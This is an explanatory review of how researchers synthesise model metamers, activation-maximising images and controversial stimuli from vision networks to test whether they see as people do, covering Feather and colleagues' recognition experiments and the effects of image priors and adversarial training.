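# Synthesised images as tests of whether deep networks see as people do

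## What is being compared, and why are photographs not enough?

A deep neural network for vision is a computer program that turns an image, represented as a grid of numbers, into an answer such as "bear" or "clock" through a long sequence of simple calculations. Engineers build these networks to sort photographs. Vision scientists also use them as models of human sight, meaning explicit proposals about what the brain computes between the eye and the moment of recognition. The obvious way to test such a proposal is to show the same photographs to people and to the network and compare their answers. The best networks do well on this test even when they work quite differently from one another, so it is little help in finding out which of them resembles human vision. Researchers therefore also use the networks to compute new images and show those to people. If a network works as human vision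 does, it should predict people's judgements of these images too.

### From pixels to a label

The classic design is the convolutional network. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces it to recordings from the visual cortex of cats, where David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found two types of cell. Simple cells respond to a bar of light at a particular orientation in one place, while complex cells respond to such a bar in any of several nearby places.

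A convolutional network imitates both. It starts with filters, which are small grids of weights. The program lays a filter over each position in the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives a large number wherever the image has an edge of that orientation. The program sets negative results to zero, and the grid of numbers that remains is a feature map. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the map. The next filters work on the pooled maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. The last layer has one unit for each category, and the unit with the highest score gives the label. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made this approach famous in 2012, chose among the thousand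 categories of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them, example by example, to reduce the network's errors.

Newer designs such as transformers replace the sliding filters with other operations, but they also work through a series of layers or blocks. A *stage* is any point in that series where a researcher can read out the responses, and an image's *representation* at that stage is the whole pattern of responses the image produces there.

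Max-pooling also gives the simplest example of an *invariance*, a change to the image that leaves the response the same. If a patch of a feature map holds the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the pooled output is 0.9. If the edge shifts by a pixel and the 0.9 moves to another corner of the same patch, the output is still 0.9. If the edge fades and the 0.9 drops to 0.5, the output also drops to 0.5. The pooled response is therefore invariant to the small shift but *sensitive* to the loss of contrast. Recognition needs both properties, because a bear in shadow is still a bear, but a fairly small change of outline can turn a picture of a bear into one of a dog.

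In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that in a feedforward network, where signals only run onward, a difference between two images $x$ and $y$ that disappears at one stage cannot come back later. If $f$ is everything up to that stage and $g$ everything after it, then $f(x) = f(y)$ guarantees $g(f(x)) = g(f(y))$. Each stage therefore keeps the invariances of the stages before it and may add more.

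### Lights that look the same

Long before deep networks existed, vision scientists studying colour worked out how to find a system's invariances without looking inside it. Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* describes the standard experiment. A viewer looks through a small hole at two patches of light side by side. One is a test light, and the other is a mixture of three fixed lights whose brightnesses the viewer can adjust separately. The viewer can match practically any test light this way, even though the two patches have quite different spectra, meaning different amounts of energy at each wavelength. Sunlight and the light from a suitably adjusted television screen are one such pair. Physically different stimuli that a given system cannot tell apart are called *metamers*.

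The explanation lies in the retina, which has three types of cone, the receptors for colour vision. A cone puts out a single number, which reflects how much light it has absorbed and carries no record of the wavelengths. For a light with energy $E(\lambda)$ at wavelength $\lambda$, and a cone of type $i$ with sensitivity $S_i(\lambda)$, the response is

$$r_i = \sum_{\lambda} E(\lambda)\, S_i(\lambda), \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

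A spectrum measured every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 gives 31 numbers, which the eye's cones reduce to three. Many spectra produce the same three numbers, and later stages of the brain cannot tell them apart, just as a later stage of a network cannot recover information that an earlier one discarded. Smith and Pokorny (2003), in *Color Matching and Color Discrimination*, therefore treat a match as a state in which the two fields generate identical neural signals.

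A match therefore shows what information the visual system discards, with no need to dissect the eye. In the nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz inferred the three receptor types from colour matching alone. But a match establishes only that two lights look the same in the same surroundings. As Heeger stresses, it does not predict what colour they will look. Matches also depend on the kind of observer, so someone with two cone types will accept matches that a person with three rejects.

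The same reasoning applies to a network. A researcher can take a photograph, called the *reference image*, and synthesise a very different image that produces nearly the same responses at a chosen stage of the network. This second image is called a *model metamer*. Experiments can then test whether people also treat the two images as equivalent.

### Measuring what people see

A researcher can read out every stage of a network but has no comparable access to a person's visual system, so the experiments depend on people's judgements. The most common task is recognition by *forced choice*, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. In the visual experiments of Feather and colleagues, participants saw an image, then a patch of noise, then 16 icons standing for 16 kinds of object, and clicked on one. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, so a score near that level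 means that the image told people almost nothing about its category. Chance depends on the number of options. A companion experiment with spoken words offered 793, which puts chance at about 0.13%, so raw percentages from the two tasks can't be compared directly. Lindsay recommends brief displays and masks, such as the patch of noise, because a feedforward network is at best a model of the first moments of seeing, before signals start to circulate between brain areas.

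Asking people whether two images are the same is a much stricter test than asking what each one shows. A person may recognise both as bears and still see at a glance that one is grainier. Feather and colleagues avoided the stricter test because people can use any visible difference, whereas training a network only to name objects doesn't require it to preserve differences that are irrelevant to the name. People who cannot recognise an image as a bear can distinguish it from a clear photograph of one, but people who do recognise it may or may not be able to tell the two apart.

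Other tasks measure degrees of similarity. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026), participants dragged six pairs of faces onto a vertical scale, with the least alike at the top. The distance between the network's representations of the two faces in each pair gives its predicted order. A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, with 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses data from an odd-one-out task, in which people see three photographs and pick the one that does not belong, so chance is one in three.

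No model can score perfectly on any of these tasks, because people disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers. The best score a model could reach, given that variability, is the *noise ceiling*. In an invented example, five people label two images. All five call the first a bear, while three call the second a dog and two call it a cat. A model that gives one answer per image can do no better than "bear" and "dog", which match 100% of the answers to the first image and 60% of the answers to the second, or 80% on average. This is the upper bound, and it is a little too high because "bear" and "dog" were chosen using the same answers they are scored against.

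The lower bound comes from predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other four. The first image still gives 100%. On the second, when one of the three people who said "dog" is left out, the rest split two against two, so a coin toss is right half the time. When one of the two who said "cat" is left out, the rest favour "dog", which is wrong. The total is 1.5 correct predictions out of 5, or 30%, which gives an average of 65% over both images. The ceiling lies between 65% and 80%, and the gap narrows as more people take part.

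Ceilings measured on real data can be surprisingly low. Avitan and Golan applied the leave-one-out method to 1,000 sets of three photographs, with 30 people judging each set, and got a ceiling of 67.8%. A model that predicts 60% of those choices is therefore only 7.8 percentage points below the ceiling.

### Why photographs leave the models tied

Photographs are not enough partly because two networks that each label 95% of them correctly must give the same label to at least 90%, however differently they work inside. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) make the general point in *Controversial stimuli* that many different networks are flexible enough to learn the labels people give, so accurate networks will mostly agree on new images of the kind they were trained on.

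In practice, networks agree even in their errors. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, compared 11 networks chosen to differ as much as possible in design and training. Of ImageNet's test photographs, 46.0% were "trivial", meaning that practically every network got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that practically every network got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could distinguish one network from another. When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, agreement between many pairs of networks fell close to chance, so those images had masked real differences. People shown one trivial and one impossible image could pick the trivial one 81% of the time, which suggests that some of the apparent likeness between people and networks comes from some pictures being easier than others.

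Careful selection of photographs helps, but properties that a scientist would like to separate tend to vary together in natural images. Guo and colleagues note that two faces that differ in three-dimensional shape, expression or gender usually differ in colour and skin texture as well. A model that compares little more than surface detail can therefore rank random pairs of faces in much the same order as one that has extracted the structure of the face.

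A network can also match people's answers by using cues that people never use. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals. Owners mostly photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wildlife with better cameras, so the classifier could score well by detecting traces of the camera. Its answers on ordinary photographs would look like a person's. Another classifier that relied on the animal's shape might score lower but be much closer to human vision.

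The example is hypothetical, but real networks do pick up traces of the camera. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that many of the 47 networks they examined carry information about the camera and about image compression, often from differences too subtle for people to notice. They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and had each network find the partner of a given photograph. Some networks with near-perfect scores fell below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. Ramos and colleagues arranged these conditions deliberately, and the effect was much weaker in some networks than in others, but the results show that networks can use camera traces as a shortcut.

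Higher accuracy also doesn't show that one network sees more like a person than another. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that as networks have approached or passed human accuracy, their match to primate vision has levelled off and in some cases got worse. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) reports a similar pattern for judging distance from a single picture, where the most human-like networks had middling accuracy.

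More data from photographs do not remove the ambiguity either. Avitan and Golan ran a simulation in which the right answer was known. They had one of 20 networks generate artificial odd-one-out choices, with as much noise as human ones, then fitted all 20 to those choices and checked whether the network that generated them predicted them best. Even with millions of choices, it did so less than 80% of the time. Researchers have good reasons to fit models to human data in this way, but the fitting causes much of the problem because it reshapes each network's representation to suit the data and so makes rival networks look alike.

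Synthesised images offer a way around this, because the experimenter can decide what stays fixed and what changes. Experimenters can use them to answer four questions. The first is whether people recognise a bear in an image that produces the same responses in a network as a photograph of a bear. The second is whether people can distinguish that image from the photograph. The third is which of two networks predicts people's answers when the networks label an image differently. It may be that neither does. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes images that one model labels a 3 and another a 7, but that look like nothing to people. The fourth is whether a small, computed change that pushes a network's answer from one category to another also shifts people's answers in the same direction.

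## How is an image made to order from a network?

All of these experiments begin with a program that gradually changes an image until a network responds to it the way the experimenter wants. The program uses much the same method used to train networks, but it adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's weights.

The experimenter chooses a starting image, often random noise, and a *loss*, which is a number that shrinks as the network's responses approach the desired ones. The program runs the image through the network and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The resulting list of numbers is the *gradient*. Each pixel $x$ then moves a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss $L$, and the cycle starts again:

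$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After hundreds or thousands of cycles the loss stops falling, and the experimenter checks whether the responses are close enough to the target.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a stage of the network simply adds them up. Many programs subtract the average brightness first, so a negative value just means a pixel darker than average. The reference image is (3, 1), and the stage's response to it is 4. To find a metamer, the program minimises the squared error:

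$$L = (x_1 + x_2 - 4)^2, \qquad \nabla L = 2\,(x_1 + x_2 - 4)\,(1, 1)$$

At the starting image (0, 0), the response is 0, which is 4 too low, and the gradient is (−8, −8). With a step size of 0.25, both pixels rise by 2 and the image becomes (2, 2), whose response is 4. At the starting image (5, −3), the response is 2 and the gradient is (−4, −4), so both pixels rise by 1 and the image becomes (6, −2), whose response is also 4. A smaller step size leads to the same two images more slowly.

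Both images are metamers of (3, 1), as is every other pair of values that adds up to 4. The starting point determines which one the program finds, because the two numbers in the gradient are always equal. Both pixels therefore always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its starting value, which is 0 in one run and 8 in the other. The difference in the reference is 2, but the stage discards it, so the loss does not depend on it.

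Something similar can happen in a real network, where a stage that discards a lot of information may leave much of the initial noise in the image. The test is still fair even though people have trouble with noisy pictures, because the leftover noise would make no difference to what they recognise if the network discarded only what human vision also discards. Feather and colleagues start from white noise because it doesn't bias the result towards any category. They concede that gradient descent may sample a network's metamers unevenly, just as it finds (2, 2) every time it starts from (0, 0). That could distort comparisons between networks, although they know of no reason to expect it.

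Real networks also take far more work. Feather and colleagues run 24,000 steps for each image and halve the maximum step size every 3,000 steps. They also had to work around the operation that sets negative results to zero. If the starting noise leaves many units at zero, slightly changing the pixels doesn't change those units' outputs, so the gradient from those units doesn't show how to adjust the pixels. Their program therefore computes gradients at the matched stage as though negative values passed through.

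### Choosing the loss

The procedure is the same whatever the experimenter is after, and only the loss changes. As before, $f(x)$ stands for the chosen stage's responses to an image $x$, and $x_0$ is the reference image. To make a metamer, the program matches the responses:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x_0) \rVert^2}{\lVert f(x_0) \rVert^2}$$

The numerator sums the squared differences over all units, and the denominator puts stages with large and small responses on the same scale.

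An experimenter may instead want to know what makes a particular unit respond most. This is *activation maximisation*, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{max}} = -\langle w, f(x) \rangle$$

where $w$ is a list of weights with a 1 for the chosen unit and a 0 for all the others. Maximising a unit in the last layer gives an image that the network scores very highly as, for example, a tree frog. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, put both losses into one framework. They also showed that if $w$ holds the reference image's own responses, the program exaggerates whatever the stage already detects in the photograph, much as a caricature does. If the program starts from a photograph and may change it only slightly, the same loss produces an adversarial perturbation.

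Maximisation has no natural stopping point. In the two-pixel example, the sum can grow without limit as the pixels get brighter, so the experimenter has to limit their range. The experimenter can instead aim for a series of set response levels. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes sets of images that should raise the response step by step at a recording site in a monkey's visual cortex.

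Here too, the resulting image depends on the starting point, so it helps to repeat the search and see what recurs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a network that predicts activity in the human brain and ran five searches for each of seven visual areas. For an area that responds strongly to faces, the layout differed between searches, but facial features appeared in all five images.

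To separate two networks A and B, the program looks for an image that A assigns to category $a$ and B to category $b$. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, minimise

$$L_{\text{sep}} = -\log p_A(a \mid x) - \log p_B(b \mid x)$$

where $p_A(a \mid x)$ is the probability that A assigns to its target category. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is about 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is about 2.31, so the program can't do well by satisfying one network and ignoring the other.

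An older method, maximum differentiation competition, changes an image to raise or lower one model's response while keeping another's fixed. Suppose the first model computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the second computes $x_1 - x_2$. Moving from (3, 1) to (4, 0) leaves the first model's response at 4 but raises the second's from 2 to 4. With more than two models, the experimenter can choose a set of images together. Guo and colleagues treated each of their candidate models in turn as the true one and looked for sets of faces on which its predictions would differ clearly from the other models' predictions.

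### From textures to networks

Matching responses is older than deep networks. Mahendran and Vedaldi trace it to Béla Julesz, who described visual textures by the statistics of simple filters. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli later synthesised new patches of texture by adjusting an image until its filter statistics matched those of a sample. Leon Gatys and colleagues got much better textures by replacing those statistics with correlations between the feature maps of a convolutional network.

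Other researchers had already used gradient descent to invert early neural networks, which means recovering an input from the responses it produced. Karen Simonyan and colleagues then applied activation maximisation to modern convolutional networks, starting from noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted a network closely modelled on AlexNet. Unlike the earlier inversions, their method favoured images that look natural. From just 1,000 numbers near the network's output, they reconstructed five visibly different images that all produced almost the same responses there. This is the ambiguity between (2, 2) and (6, −2) on a much larger scale.

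### Image priors

A constraint that keeps synthesised images smooth or natural-looking is an *image prior*. The simplest kind is a penalty $R(x)$ added to the loss, so that the program minimises $L(x) + \lambda R(x)$. A larger $\lambda$ gives the penalty more weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi used one penalty to keep pixel values within a normal range and another, *total variation*, to keep neighbouring pixels similar:

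$$R_{\text{TV}}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[ (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right]^{\beta/2}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column. With $\beta = 1$, sharp spikes appeared in the reconstructions. Setting $\beta = 2$ removed the spikes but made the edges look washed out. Engineers at Google found that a less direct method, shifting the image at random during synthesis, gave sharper results.

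In the two-pixel example, the smoothness penalty $\lambda(x_1 - x_2)^2$ makes (2, 2) the best answer from every starting point. The reference image now scores worse than its metamer, because its pixels differ. A penalty can also make the match worse. If the program adds $0.5\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ to discourage extreme pixel values, the best image is (1.6, 1.6), with a response of 3.2 instead of 4. Feather and colleagues found the same problem in a real network, AlexNet. With the heaviest of three smoothness penalties, only 2 of 400 images made from an early stage passed their checks. They had to weight the penalty differently at different stages, and even then the matches tended to be worse than without the penalties.

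A stronger prior comes from a network that has learned to make images. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network that classifies images as real or generated. The two networks are trained in competition. The experimenter then keeps only the generator $G$ and searches for a list of numbers $z$ that gives a low loss $L(G(z))$. Because the search changes $z$ and not the pixels directly, every candidate image has the kind of structure that the generator learned.

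*Diffusion models* start with pure noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image emerges. With *guidance*, the program also adjusts the image slightly at each step to lower the loss. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, used guidance to make images of handwritten digits on which two classifiers disagree. They chose this method because people often cannot recognise images made without a prior such as a diffusion model, so those images have less effect on people's judgements. According to *NEvo* (2026), which extends synthesis to video, GANs and diffusion models are now common in work that uses networks to find images that activate particular brain areas.

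A prior can hide a network's departure from human perception. A metamer may look like a bear because of the prior rather than the network. Generators may even add some human-like perception themselves. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares 25 image and video generators with people's ratings of how natural images look. Like people, the generators penalise distortions in upright faces far more than in upside-down ones. People might therefore recognise a face in a synthesised image because of what the generator learned about faces, even if the tested network had discarded the information about the face.

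A smoothness penalty can also remove useful evidence. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that networks that fail to control neurons tend to produce very fine-grained changes to images, and a smoothness penalty suppresses these changes. Feather and colleagues therefore left priors out of their main experiments. When they tried a smoothness penalty, the metamers became only somewhat easier to recognise.

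Reznik and colleagues have a good reason to do the opposite. Most classifiers learn to tell kinds of objects apart but never learn to reject pictures of nothing. Confidently labelling meaningless noise "lion" is certainly unlike human vision, but it is little evidence of whether a network places the boundary between lions and dogs where people do. Testing that requires images that people can classify.

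Whether to use a prior therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A metamer test measures what information survives in the network's responses, and a prior puts back information that those responses may lack. In a search for images on which two networks give different answers, both networks receive the same image, so the prior does not supply either answer. But it limits the search to images that the generator can make, so the program may miss other images on which the answers differ.

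### Searching without gradients

Computing a gradient requires access to every layer of a network. A company may offer its network only as a service that returns category scores, and nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain. In such cases experimenters can use *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (CMA-ES), which needs only the outputs.

CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates at random from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them and ranks them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates, stretches it in the directions that have improved the scores, and draws the next batch from the new distribution. Suppose that in the two-pixel example the centre is (0, 0) and the candidates are (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −1). Their squared errors are 4, 25 and 20.25, so the centre moves towards (1, 1). As *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with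 neuro-evolution* (2025) explains, CMA-ES uses only the ranking, not the exact scores, which makes it less sensitive to noise. This helps with neurons, because their responses to the same image vary. *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) describes using such methods to find images that make real neurons respond strongly.

Using CMA-ES to search over pixels directly would be impractical. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and describing how they all vary together takes about 11 billion numbers. Researchers therefore usually combine CMA-ES with a generator. Reznik and colleagues search over only 130 values, so describing how they vary together takes 8,515 numbers. They try 22 images in each batch.

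Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, also use CMA-ES with a generator, but they look for extreme invariances. Their program searches for an image that differs as much as possible from the reference but still produces the same response in a chosen unit. In the two-pixel example it would rank (6, −2) above (2, 2), because (6, −2) is three times as far from (3, 1). These two goals conflict, so there is no single best image. The program therefore favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both. Difference can be measured in the pixels or at a stage of the network before the chosen unit. When they measured it in pixels, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. When they measured it at later stages, texture and pose changed instead.

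### Checking that it worked

Synthesis can stall before the responses match, so a low loss is not enough. It is also hard to set a threshold for a match, because even two unrelated photographs may produce fairly similar responses. Feather and colleagues therefore compared their metamers with a million random pairs of training images. They kept a metamer only if its responses matched those of its reference far more closely than the responses to two randomly paired images matched each other.

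They required this on three measures. Two were correlations, which can be perfect even when every response is half as large as it should be. The third was the signal-to-noise ratio, which does detect such errors:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum a^2}{\sum (a - a')^2}$$

Here $a$ stands for the responses to the reference and $a'$ for the responses to the metamer. The ratio is only 6 decibels if every response is half the right size, and at least 40 decibels if every response is within 1% of the right value.

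The network also had to put the metamer in the same category as the reference. An exact match would guarantee this, but synthesis only gets close, and later layers could magnify a small error. Very few images passed the comparison with random pairs but failed this check. The two images' activations can differ at stages before the matched one, just as (2, 2) and (3, 1) have different pixels but the same sum.

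Not every study requires such a close match. In one test by Tausani and colleagues, the unit's response to the supposedly invariant images was on average 34% lower than its response to the reference. The images show what the unit tolerates fairly well, but they aren't strictly metamers.

Researchers must check that two networks disagree about an image meant to separate them. Golan and colleagues kept only images that scored at least 0.75 out of 1 on their measure of disagreement, and for some pairs of networks and digits the program found none. In those cases, it is hard to tell whether no such image exists, because both networks have the same boundary between the digits, or the program stopped too soon.

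## Can people recognise images that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph?

The matched stage responds in nearly the same way to a metamer that passes these checks and to its reference photograph. If human vision discards the same information when people recognise objects, they should give both images the same name. A metamer of a bear should still look like a bear, even if it looks odd in other ways. If people see only noise, the stage has discarded something they need to recognise a bear.

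### The logic of the test

Suppose a stage keeps only the average colour of an image. Any image with the same average brown as a photograph of a bear is then a metamer of that photograph, whether it shows a wooden chair or is just a plain brown square. People wouldn't call either image a bear, so the stage has an invariance that human recognition lacks.

If a stage discards almost nothing, its metamers look nearly identical to the photograph, and people recognise them easily. Early stages of real networks are usually like this. Later stages cannot recover information that an earlier stage discarded, so the set of metamers never shrinks from one stage to the next. The test shows at which stage the set begins to include images that people can't recognise. For a network to reproduce human vision, its metamers from every stage would have to be recognisable, but this is not sufficient, since a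 program that merely copied the image from stage to stage would also pass.

Researchers disagree about what should count as equivalent. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) points out that some studies of metamers require only that people put two images in the same category, while others require that the images look the same. Feather and colleagues used the category test because their networks learned only to name things. Failing this more lenient test is more serious, because a network that fails it would also fail the strict one.

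Success is harder to interpret than failure. People may recognise a metamer because it is almost a copy of the photograph, as with most early stages of the network, or they may recognise it even though it looks clearly different. In the second case, the network has discarded a lot of visible detail but kept what people need to recognise the image.

### From photographs to noise

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) introduced model metamers in a study of image and speech networks. People recognised metamers from the early layers but not from the deeper ones. The 2023 study tested many more networks and set explicit standards for a successful match.

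For the visual experiments, Feather and colleagues took 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 for each of 16 categories such as bear, clock and truck, and synthesised metamers of them from several stages of each network. Participants did the task online, seeing each image for 300 milliseconds and then a patch of noise for another 300. For any given photograph, a participant saw either the original or one of its metamers, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

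People in online experiments don't always pay attention, so participants had to get at least 7 of 12 trial images right before starting the main experiment. The main experiment also included 16 trials that simply showed one of the icons, and the analysis left out anyone who missed more than one of these. Of the 341 people who started one of the 12 visual experiments, 270 met this standard. They recognised ordinary photographs at least as accurately as an earlier group tested in the laboratory, which scored about 89%, so carelessness is unlikely to explain poor scores on metamers.

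The first experiment used five networks trained on ImageNet and had 22 participants. The networks differed widely in depth and design, and four ranked among the eleven best at predicting brain responses at the time. People's recognition fell from stage to stage in all five networks and ended close to the chance level of 6.25%. Five more networks, trained on larger collections of images, gave the same result with 21 participants. The difference between people and network was statistically significant for all ten networks.

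The networks themselves classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs because the researchers had discarded any metamer that the network put in a different category from its reference photograph. Even so, a network could label a patch of coloured static "bear" with as much confidence as it labelled the photograph from which the static was generated.

People's mistakes also showed no relation to the original image. If the late-stage metamers had kept, for example, the rough outline of an animal, people might have mistaken bears for dogs more often than for clocks. Feather and colleagues compared the pattern of errors between two halves of the participants and found no reliable agreement for the late stages, so people were apparently just guessing.

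### Could the search be at fault?

People may have failed to recognise some of the images because the program had not found proper metamers. One referee, whose report appears with NeurIPS's *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), noted that the network responses to some of the images had a correlation of only 0.9 with the responses to the originals. A better match existed, since the original photograph matches itself perfectly. The referee added that matching seemed to get harder in deeper layers, which is also where people stopped recognising the images.

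The 2023 results largely answer this. The matches were typically very close, with correlations near 1, and the small remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognise. Feather and colleagues also tried other search procedures, which changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognised few of them.

Uneven sampling is a more limited problem. A single unrecognisable metamer shows that a network has an invariance that people lack, however the search found it. But a network with many unrecognisable metamers that the search seldom reaches would score better than a network with only a few that the search reaches every time. So the test is more reliable for showing that networks differ from people than for ranking the networks.

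The choice of loss turns out to matter much more than the starting point. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, set out to explain why some researchers had concluded that the late layers of networks share human invariances and others that they don't. They changed the starting noise and found that it generally made little difference. Then they compared three kinds of loss. One simply matched the responses. Another added image priors, including a smoothness penalty. The third added a term that rewards images for looking *unlike* the reference:

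$$L(x) = \frac{\lVert f(x) - f(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert f(x_0) \rVert} - \lambda\, d(x, x_0)$$

Here $d$ estimates how different two images look to people. Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS, a measure that compares the responses of a network's early layers and that its makers adjusted to fit human judgements of similarity. They also used LPIPS to score each network by how often its synthesised images were closer to the reference photograph than to the starting noise. A standard ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, scored 0% with simple matching and about 16% with image priors. A robust ResNet50 scored 51% with simple matching, but only 14% when the program searched for images unlike the reference. The scores of two other robust networks trained on ImageNet fell to 11% and below 1%.

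The scores support the concern that priors make a network look better than it is, and they show that a hostile search gives nearly all networks the same low score. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend simple matching for comparing networks, and they asked people only about images made that way. Some of the low scores from the hostile search may reflect weaknesses in LPIPS itself, because the program searched for images that LPIPS rates as different and then used LPIPS to score them.

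### Changing how the networks learn

If the search isn't the cause, the training might be. Most of these networks learned from labelled photographs, which is not how children learn to see. *Self-supervised* networks don't need labels. During training, the program makes two versions of the same photograph, for example by cropping it differently, and adjusts the weights so that the network's representations of the two versions become more alike. Many such methods also make the representations of different photographs less alike.

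Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks against supervised networks of the same design. Some of the self-supervised networks had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition was still low and approached chance by the final stage. This is surprising because self-supervised training is designed to create invariances. The training made the networks ignore cropping and similar changes, but it evidently didn't stop them from ignoring much else.

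Another possible explanation was that networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, so a network may label a cat-shaped patch of elephant skin an elephant. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which the photographs have been given misleading textures, makes networks rely more on shape, but it had no detectable effect on how well people recognised the metamers. Recognition among 21 participants fell just as it did for ordinary networks, both for a ResNet50 and for AlexNet.

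*Adversarial training* did help. Engineers developed it to protect networks against adversarial perturbations, which can turn a network's "bear" into "clock" without any change that a person would notice. At each training step, the program uses gradients to find a small change to the photograph that makes the network's answer as wrong as possible. It adds the change to the photograph, keeps the correct label, and adjusts the weights to get the altered image right:

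$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a training photograph, $y$ for its label and $\delta$ for the change. The inner part is a search for the most damaging change of size $\varepsilon$ or less, and the outer part is a search for weights that keep the average damage low. One common limit on size caps the change to each pixel value, for example at 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Another caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical cap on length is 3. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, a change of that length is about two brightness steps per value, which is hard to see.

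Feather and colleagues tested five visual networks trained this way, which varied in design and perturbation size. People recognised metamers from all five significantly better than metamers from ordinary networks of the same design, but they still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs. The scores probably overstate how closely the networks match human perception, because people choosing from only 16 options can often guess correctly from a badly distorted image.

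Feather and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with random changes of the same size. These networks did not show the same benefit, so training on slightly altered photographs does not by itself explain the improvement. Random changes hardly test a network's weak points, because most of their effects cancel out. Suppose a unit multiplies each of an image's 150,528 values by either 1 or −1 and adds up the results, and the program may raise or lower each value by one step. If every change is matched to the unit's weights, the total shifts by 150,528 steps. If the changes are random, the typical shift is the square root of 150,528, or about 388 steps.

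The pattern is much the same in hearing. To test two speech-recognition networks, Feather and colleagues had 20 people listen to two-second clips and type the word in the middle, out of 793 possible words. Metamers from the late stages sounded like noise, and people recognised far fewer words in them. As with images, adversarial training generally helped and random changes did not. Adversarial training helped more when the program altered the cochleagram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, than when it altered the raw sound wave. This suggests that changing a network's intermediate representations during training may sometimes work better than changing its input.

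Nanda and colleagues confirmed the benefit for vision with a different task. Participants saw a synthesised image and chose whether it looked more like the reference photograph or the noise from which the search began. They picked the photograph 5% of the time for the ordinary ResNet50 and 99.5% of the time for a robust one. This test is easy to pass, because even a trace of the photograph makes an image look less like pure noise. In a harder task, participants matched each synthesised image to one of three similar photographs, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For three robust networks trained on ImageNet, they were right between 88% and 97% of the time. These images therefore kept a good deal of detail from the particular photograph, even though Feather and colleagues found that people couldn't name all such images.

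Nanda and colleagues also found that the effect of self-supervision depends on what it is combined with. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and estimated people's judgements with LPIPS. Combining self-supervised and adversarial training gave the best scores, in some cases better than supervised adversarial training early and midway through training. The usual ways of varying training photographs, such as flipping them and shifting their colours, helped some robust networks but not ordinary ones.

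### Is the improvement just smoothness?

Metamers from adversarially trained networks look less like static than those from ordinary networks, which may give too much weight to very fine detail. Adversarial training may therefore make metamers easier to recognise only because it makes them smoother. If so, adding a smoothness penalty to the search for an ordinary network's metamers should make them just as recognisable.

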